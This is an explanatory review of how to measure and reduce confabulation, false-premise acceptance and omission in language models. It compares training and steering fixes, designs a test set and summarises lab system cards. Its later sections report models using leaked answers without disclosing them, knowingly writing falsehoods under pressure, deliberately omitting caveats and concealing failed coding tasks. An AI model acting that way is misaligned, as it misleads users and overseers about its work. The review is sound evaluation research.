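Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, instead of on its own answers, lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. A developer who reuses old anti-sycophancy data could therefore introduce many new factual errors.

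All the users in these tests suggested wrong answers, so a model could score well by ignoring opinions altogether, but it would then ignore valid corrections too. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models may have learned to ignore too much, though they found little sign of it in their limited tests of instruction-following.

Consistency training is also hard to apply to presuppositions. A developer can delete "I like answer A" from a prompt without changing the question, but removing the assumed examination from "What did the chest examination show?" leaves no question to answer. The developer would have to supply the correction, which consistency training is meant to avoid.

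### Side effects of persona steering

Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait while a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of that trait. The model's weights then need to shift less toward the trait to fit the examples, and the developer removes the direction after training. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied this method separately to sycophancy and hallucination, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

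| Model | Trait steered | Trait score after steering | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Unsafe compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | Rose slightly |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% | Not stated |
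| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% | Levelled off at 25–30% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% | Levelled off at 37–43% |

(The arrows compare fine-tuning without steering and with the strongest steering. Without steering, trait scores were 89% to 100%.)

Steering against hallucination reduced successful attacks far more than it reduced hallucination. The hallucination examples had probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering may mostly have prevented that damage, so the result doesn't clearly show that invention and harmful compliance share a cause. MMLU scores barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the effect.

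Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals. The large falls in successful attacks are credible because they appeared in all three models, and a third safety test, StrongREJECT, showed the same trend. The small shifts from steering against sycophancy are much less certain. If HarmBench used 400 prompts, successful attacks on Llama would have risen from about 33 to 48, which could be chance.

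The audit measured each trait only after steering against that trait, so it can't show whether reducing sycophancy makes a model hallucinate more, or whether reducing hallucination makes it more sycophantic.

### When does a more complete answer become less accurate?

Asking for completeness tends to make an answer longer. Whether the extra length is worth the added risk of invention depends on which facts it adds. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured this by extracting reference facts from retrieved documents and having a model rate each from 1 to 5 for relevance and salience. Each rating is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two. Fact recall becomes:

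weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all reference facts

Suppose a consultation has three facts, with importance scores of 2 for a penicillin allergy, 1.5 for a cough and 0.5 for the patient's job. A note that leaves out only the allergy or only the job has an ordinary recall of 2/3. The weighted recall is 2/4, or 0.50, without the allergy and 3.5/4, or 0.875, without the job.

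The next table uses unweighted recall on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers.

| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

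GPT-4o mini made more claims than Llama 3.1 8B and had higher recall and precision. Gemini made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o mini, but gained only 1.8 points of recall and lost 10 points of precision. Qwen wrote about as much as GPT-4o mini but covered far less, so choosing the right facts matters more than length.

The loss of precision from making more claims also depended on the task. On biographies, Gemini had the highest precision and the highest recall, despite making more claims than most of the other models. On a third set, LongForm, it made more than twice as many claims as GPT-4o mini, but its recall was only 1.1 points higher and its precision was 8.9 points lower.

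These comparisons are between models, so they don't show what happens when a user asks one model for a fuller answer. Precision is also measured by support in the retrieved documents, and long answers may contain true details that those documents don't mention. That would exaggerate how much accuracy falls as answers get longer.

Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. Asking for "more detail" could therefore add mostly minor facts, whereas a checklist that names allergies targets the important omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* offers some support for checking items individually, since GPT-5.1 omitted few words and wrongly included few when it reasoned before writing its word lists.

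### Instructions to be brief

Shortening answers can directly cause omissions. In an example from *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a user asked a Mistral model to explain a fallacy and give five examples. The original answer took 618 tokens (words or word fragments). With a simple length control, the answer stopped after 390 tokens, partway through the third example. A version with safeguards for completeness gave all five in 421. This is only one case, but it shows that an answer can be much shorter and still include what the user asked for.

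Asking for short answers can also affect how models handle false premises. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 non-reasoning models with questions about made-up stories, most of them from satirical websites. Compared with neutral instructions, requests for short answers significantly reduced 11 models' resistance to misinformation, by up to 20%. Some questions assumed something false, while others were reasonable questions that a satirist had answered falsely. The score therefore combines premise acceptance with repeating falsehoods unprompted.

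*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) attributes the result to length, because identifying the false assumption, explaining the error and giving the correct information takes more words than going along with the user. But a correction can be short, as when a model writes "No examination took place" instead of "Chest clear". The model may also take the instruction to mean that it should answer only what the user asked.

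*Phare* separately tested whether a confident tone made models less likely to reject false claims. Six models were significantly affected by both tone and brevity, four only by tone, five only by brevity and two by neither. All three Claude models were affected only by brevity. So a developer could make a model resistant to confident users and still have it accept false premises in short answers. The two tests used different questions, though, and a significant result in one model but not another doesn't prove that the models differ.

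*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting explicit false claims but no better at noticing subtle false premises. This update doesn't include a new brevity comparison. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that placed 300 false claims inside ordinary tasks, with an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared on their own but only 10.0% when they appeared inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%.

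Each claim had up to ten task versions, and the paper reports how many attempts it took to suppress a correction, so the rates may describe the worst of several attempts, not a typical one. The experiment also combined the instruction that discouraged comments with a role and a required output format, so it doesn't isolate that instruction's effect.

Chen and colleagues restored some corrections using a steering direction derived from the same claims presented alone and inside tasks. In Qwen3.5 9B, this produced corrections in 58.2% of cases where there had been none. The direction is the same whatever the user writes, so it could also make the model challenge true claims more often. A second method, which amplified the part of the prompt containing the claim, was the only one tested that didn't reduce reasoning scores in either of two models.

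Brief answers can also be more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that asking large models for short answers raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. But large models had done worse than small ones on all 115 problems used, so almost any change of prompt might have helped. The gap between large and small models didn't shrink on reading comprehension, where an answer may depend on several sentences. None of the problems tested false premises.

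### The evidence for each fix

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested the failure, "inferred" means the evidence comes from a related measure, and "unknown" means the available studies give no clear answer. Evidence about resistance to a user's stated opinion counts as "inferred" for premise acceptance.

| Fix | Confabulation | Premise acceptance | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality training that rewards only truth | Measured: falls | Unknown | Inferred: can rise |
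| Factuality training that also rewards coverage | Measured: falls | Unknown | Inferred: falls |
| Training to abstain | Measured: falls when information is missing | Unknown | Inferred: can rise |
| Instruction to point out false premises | Inferred: wrong corrections can add some | Measured: falls, but false challenges rise | Unknown |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | Unknown | Inferred: falls, but models may reject valid corrections | Unknown |
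| SMART | Unknown | Inferred: falls, with better acceptance of valid corrections | Unknown |
| Joint training on pressure and evidence | Inferred: varies | Inferred: falls in some models | Unknown |
| Consistency training on the model's own answers | Inferred: little change | Inferred: falls | Unknown |
| Persona steering against sycophancy | Unknown | Inferred: falls | Unknown |
| Persona steering against hallucination | Measured: falls, but only slightly in Llama | Unknown | Unknown |
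| Steering towards correction | Unknown | Measured: falls, false challenges unknown | Unknown |
| Request for a more complete answer | Inferred: can rise | Unknown | Inferred: falls, with diminishing returns |
| Checking each item before listing | Inferred: falls | Unknown | Measured: falls on word lists |
| Instruction to be brief | Inferred: falls on some problems | Measured in a mixed test: rises in 11 of 17 models | Inferred: can rise |

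## How should an evaluation measure the three separately?

Many cells in the last table are marked "unknown" because researchers tested a fix on the failure they hoped to reduce and did not count the other two. An evaluator could fill those cells by measuring four rates on one set of documents. The design below uses consultation transcripts, but contracts or meeting minutes would also work.

### Building the test set

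Each transcript needs two requests, one that assumes something true about the consultation and one that assumes something false. Suppose the patient in the telephone call also read out a temperature from a home thermometer. A request for a note "including the temperature reading" has a true premise, and a request for a note "including what the chest examination showed" has a false one.

This pair has a flaw if every transcript is a telephone call. A model could learn to object whenever it saw the word "examination", without reading the transcript. The wording of SelfAware's questions gave away many of the unanswerable ones in much the same way. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a clinic visit in which the doctor listened to the patient's chest but nobody took a temperature:

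| The doctor asks for | Telephone call | Clinic visit |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature reading | Sound premise | False premise |
| The chest examination findings | False premise | Sound premise |

Each wording now appears once with a sound premise and once with a false one, so the request alone gives nothing away.

Before seeing any model's notes, the evaluator also lists the facts that each note must contain. Two people who know the work should grade each fact's importance, for example 3 for critical, 2 for important and 1 for minor, and settle their disagreements in advance. Clinicians who reviewed possible omissions for *OmitEHR* often disagreed about which ones mattered, so it is worth reporting how often the two graders differed.

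The list should be the same for both requests. The temperature belongs on the telephone list because the patient has a cough. The list should leave out the fact that no chest examination took place, because failing to correct the doctor about that already counts as premise acceptance.

Each note then gets three checks. The check for confabulation compares every claim with the transcript and does not count the request as evidence. The check for premise acceptance looks for a challenge to the premise, which the evaluator already knows to be sound or false. The check for omission looks for the required facts one by one, since model judges do badly when asked whether anything is missing. Whoever checks the notes should not know which model or version wrote them.

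### The four rates

- **Confabulation rate** = unsupported claims that the user did not supply ÷ all claims
- **Premise acceptance rate** = false premises accepted ÷ requests with a false premise
- **False challenge rate** = sound premises disputed ÷ requests with a sound premise
- **Omission rate** = weight of the required facts missing without notice ÷ weight of all required facts

The main confabulation rate should come only from requests with sound premises, so that premise acceptance does not affect it. The rate for false-premise requests is still useful as a separate figure.

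The omission rate is one minus the importance-weighted recall that Jafari and colleagues use, except that an allergy does not count as omitted if the note contains "Allergies: see transcript".

A model can lower its confabulation rate by padding its notes with trivial facts, so the evaluator should also report the number of unsupported claims per note.

Some notes will neither accept nor correct a false premise, because the model leaves out the chest. The evaluation should count these separately, since a fix that only made notes shorter could lower the acceptance rate even if the model never corrected a doctor. It should also count refusals, because a model that openly declined to write any notes would score 0 on all four rates.

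### Two models with the same accuracy

The following numbers are invented. Models A and B each write 200 notes from 100 transcripts, half for requests with sound premises and half for requests with false ones. Every note contains 20 claims, and the required facts for each transcript have a total weight of 20. Both models write 120 notes without any of the four errors, so a single accuracy score would be 60% for each.

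| Rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation, sound premises | 120 of 2,000 claims (6%) | 20 of 2,000 claims (1%) |
| Premise acceptance | 10 of 100 requests (10%) | 40 of 100 requests (40%) |
| False challenge | 10 of 100 requests (10%) | 2 of 100 requests (2%) |
| Omission | 160 of 4,000 in weight (4%) | 480 of 4,000 in weight (12%) |

The two models need different safeguards. A hospital using model A would benefit most from checking each claim against the transcript. The same check would find few invented claims in model B's notes and none of the missing facts. A hospital using model B would need to check the notes against a list of facts they should include, and also check what the doctor's request assumes.

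The results also depend on how the evaluator labels a sentence such as "Chest clear on examination", which counts as both premise acceptance and confabulation under the labelling rule.

Suppose model A added an invented finding in 5 of the 10 cases where it accepted a false premise, and model B did so in 30 of 40. Suppose also that each model made as many other unsupported claims in these notes as in its notes for sound requests. The rates for the 100 false-premise requests then depend on the rule:

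| Label for an accepted premise with an invented finding | A: confabulation | A: premise acceptance | B: confabulation | B: premise acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.25% | 10% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Confabulation only | 6.25% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Premise acceptance only | 6% | 10% | 1% | 40% |

Counting these errors only as confabulation shrinks the gap in premise acceptance between the models from 30 points to 5, which hides most of model B's main weakness. Counting them only as premise acceptance cuts model B's confabulation rate by more than half. Using both labels avoids these distortions, but adding the two rates would then overstate the total number of errors, because 30 of model B's sentences would count twice.

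### Testing a fix

To test a fix, the evaluator runs the same requests with and without it and records the change in all four rates. Each fix becomes one row of a matrix. Here is an invented row for model B, with an instruction to point out anything in the request that the transcript contradicts or does not support:

| Fix | Confabulation | Premise acceptance | False challenge | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
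| Instruction to question the request | 1% → 1.5% | 40% → 22% | 2% → 14% | 12% → 13% |

An evaluator who counted only accepted false premises would call this a success and miss the extra disputes over sound ones. False premises are probably much rarer in a clinic than in a test where they make up half the requests. If 1 request in 20 has a false premise, then among 1,000 requests the instruction would prevent 9 accepted false premises (18% of 50) and cause 114 extra disputes over sound ones (12% of 950). Wagner's real experiment with a similar instruction covered the two middle columns, but did not measure omission or confabulation in answers to sound questions.

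To distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to object, the evaluator could vary the instruction's strength and compare fixes at the same false challenge rate, as the utility-error curve does for wrong answers. Including a neutral instruction of similar length also helps, because almost any prompt change can move the results a little.

Changes in length can also produce a misleading row, since shorter notes tend to omit more and invent less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one way to adjust for length on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The test gives credit for each listed criterion an answer meets, so longer answers have more chances to score. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

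That adjustment is less suitable for measuring omission because it deducts the same amount whether the extra 500 characters mention a penicillin allergy or are just padding. It is better to set the same length limit for every version and report the average length next to the four rates.

### How many items does it take?

Small test sets can't detect modest improvements. With 100 false premises and an acceptance rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a fall to 15% could easily be chance. For two separate groups of items, the number needed in each group is:

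*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the fix, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change from *p*₁ to *p*₂. For a fall from 20% to 15%, *n* is about 905 items per group. Larger effects need far fewer, so the fall from 40% to 22% in the invented row would need only about 100 per group.

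Running the same items with and without the fix usually reduces the number of items needed, because both runs then have the same mix of easy and hard items. The number then depends on how many results the fix changes. If it corrects 7% of the items and spoils 2%, the evaluator needs about 280 items, each run twice. If it corrects 12% and spoils 7%, the net improvement is still 5 points, but the evaluator needs about 590 items.

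Several things push the numbers up:

- **Four rates:** Testing each rate at the 5% level gives up to a one-in-five chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. A stricter level of 1.25% for each raises the 905 to about 1,290.
- **Grading errors:** Suppose a judge catches 80% of accepted premises and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. True rates of 20% and 15% would then appear as 20% and 16.25%, and the evaluator would need about 1,650 items per group.
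- **Related claims:** Claims in the same note tend to be right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 20 claims carry only as much information as about seven independent ones. For confabulation and omission, the evaluator should therefore calculate margins of error from whole transcripts, not individual claims or facts.

Asking a model for several notes on each transcript gives a steadier result for that transcript, but does not replace having more transcripts.

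### What laboratories report now

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model, reports separate results for factual hallucinations, input hallucinations and false premises. These categories are similar but not identical to the three used here.

The factual tests use obscure questions and report a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The input tests use two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks for something the model has no tool to do, such as running code. In the other, something is missing from the request, such as an attachment the user mentions but did not include. A model that summarises a missing attachment has both accepted a false premise and confabulated, so Anthropic's "input hallucinations" include both failures.

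The false-premise test uses made-up concepts, theories and research. Anthropic first asks whether each one exists ("Does X exist?") and then asks a question that assumes it does ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic calls a model dishonest if it says X doesn't exist when asked directly but goes along with the premise in the second question. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models tested.

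Asking both ways, as Lachenmaier and colleagues did with political claims, helps to separate acceptance from ignorance. But the dishonesty rate leaves out cases where a model treats the made-up theory as real both times, although these mislead the user just as badly. The premise acceptance rate above would include these cases. Anthropic's test also has no matching questions about real theories, so it can't measure how often a model disputes a sound premise.

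For the input tests, Anthropic selected prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate. This raises that model's hallucination rate, as Anthropic acknowledges in the card, so the improvement since Opus 4.6 looks larger than it would on other prompts. An evaluator who builds a test set from one model's failures should leave that model out of the comparison.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer input hallucinations than in earlier models but less honesty under pressure. The second finding comes from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a user or the developer's instructions push it to. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to write, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but treated the request as low-harm.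 The test used 904 prompts, about as many as the calculation above requires to detect a fall from 20% to 15%.

Mythos 5.1 also abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. A net score may not show this kind of change. A model with 78 right answers, 21 wrong and 1 abstention has the same net score as one with 70 right, 13 wrong and 17 abstentions, but it gives users more wrong answers. The card's honesty section has no separate test for false premises, unlike the April card's.

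The September card measures omission directly but roughly. In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, another Claude model plays out a scenario and a judge model scores the result on several dozen measures. One is "important omissions", defined as failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models on the measures of misleading users that Anthropic does not single out, including this one.

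However, the card describes no list of required facts for the judge to check, and the judges that Fox and colleagues tested without such a list barely did better than chance at detecting omissions. Anthropic's judge was a newer and stronger model, so it may do better, but the card does not report how many omissions it misses. The judge also scores every session on nearly every measure, including sessions with little opportunity for the failure being measured. Anthropic therefore says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

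Another test in the card is narrower but easier to interpret, because it concerns one known fact. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files, then checked whether they told the user where their answers came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and the differences between Mythos 5.1 and several other Claude models were not statistically significant.

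Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language, and found cases where Mythos 5.1 appeared to consider a caveat important but left it out of its reply. This is evidence that some omissions are not oversights. But the card gives no rate, the translations may be imperfect, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the sessions as concerning.

OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported an error by an earlier model. It measures how often a new model's response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the reported error. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second. If some of the conversations came from Sol, the comparison favours Astra, because those conversations were selected for Sol's errors. Anthropic's prompts count against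 Opus 4.6 for the same reason. Neither measure distinguishes an invented fact from an accepted premise.

Readers also need to know how many items a test contains in order to judge its results. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who point out that the Astra card does not give this number for OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

In OpenAI's closest test of omission, the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI checks whether the model's final message mentions this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. As in Anthropic's test with leaked answers, the evaluator knows exactly which fact the reply should contain. A consultation note may need to contain a dozen such facts, so the evaluator needs a list of them.

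| Failure | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Net score on factual questions, input hallucination rate | Net score, judge's score for input hallucination | Share of responses with any factual error |
| Premise acceptance | Measured, except when the model also accepts the premise in a direct question | Related test only (MASK) | Not separated from other factual errors |
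| False challenge | Not measured by the false-premise test | Not measured by the honesty tests | Not measured by the hallucination tests |
| Omission | Not measured by the honesty tests | Judge's score, plus silence about leaked answers | Silence about a broken search tool |

Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November 2026, and their tests may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's latest system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failures in coding tasks twice as often as another model in OpenAI's tests, but does not name the other model. Even if the figure is right, concealing a failure could mean leaving it out of the report or falsely claiming success, and an evaluation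 would need to count the two separately.
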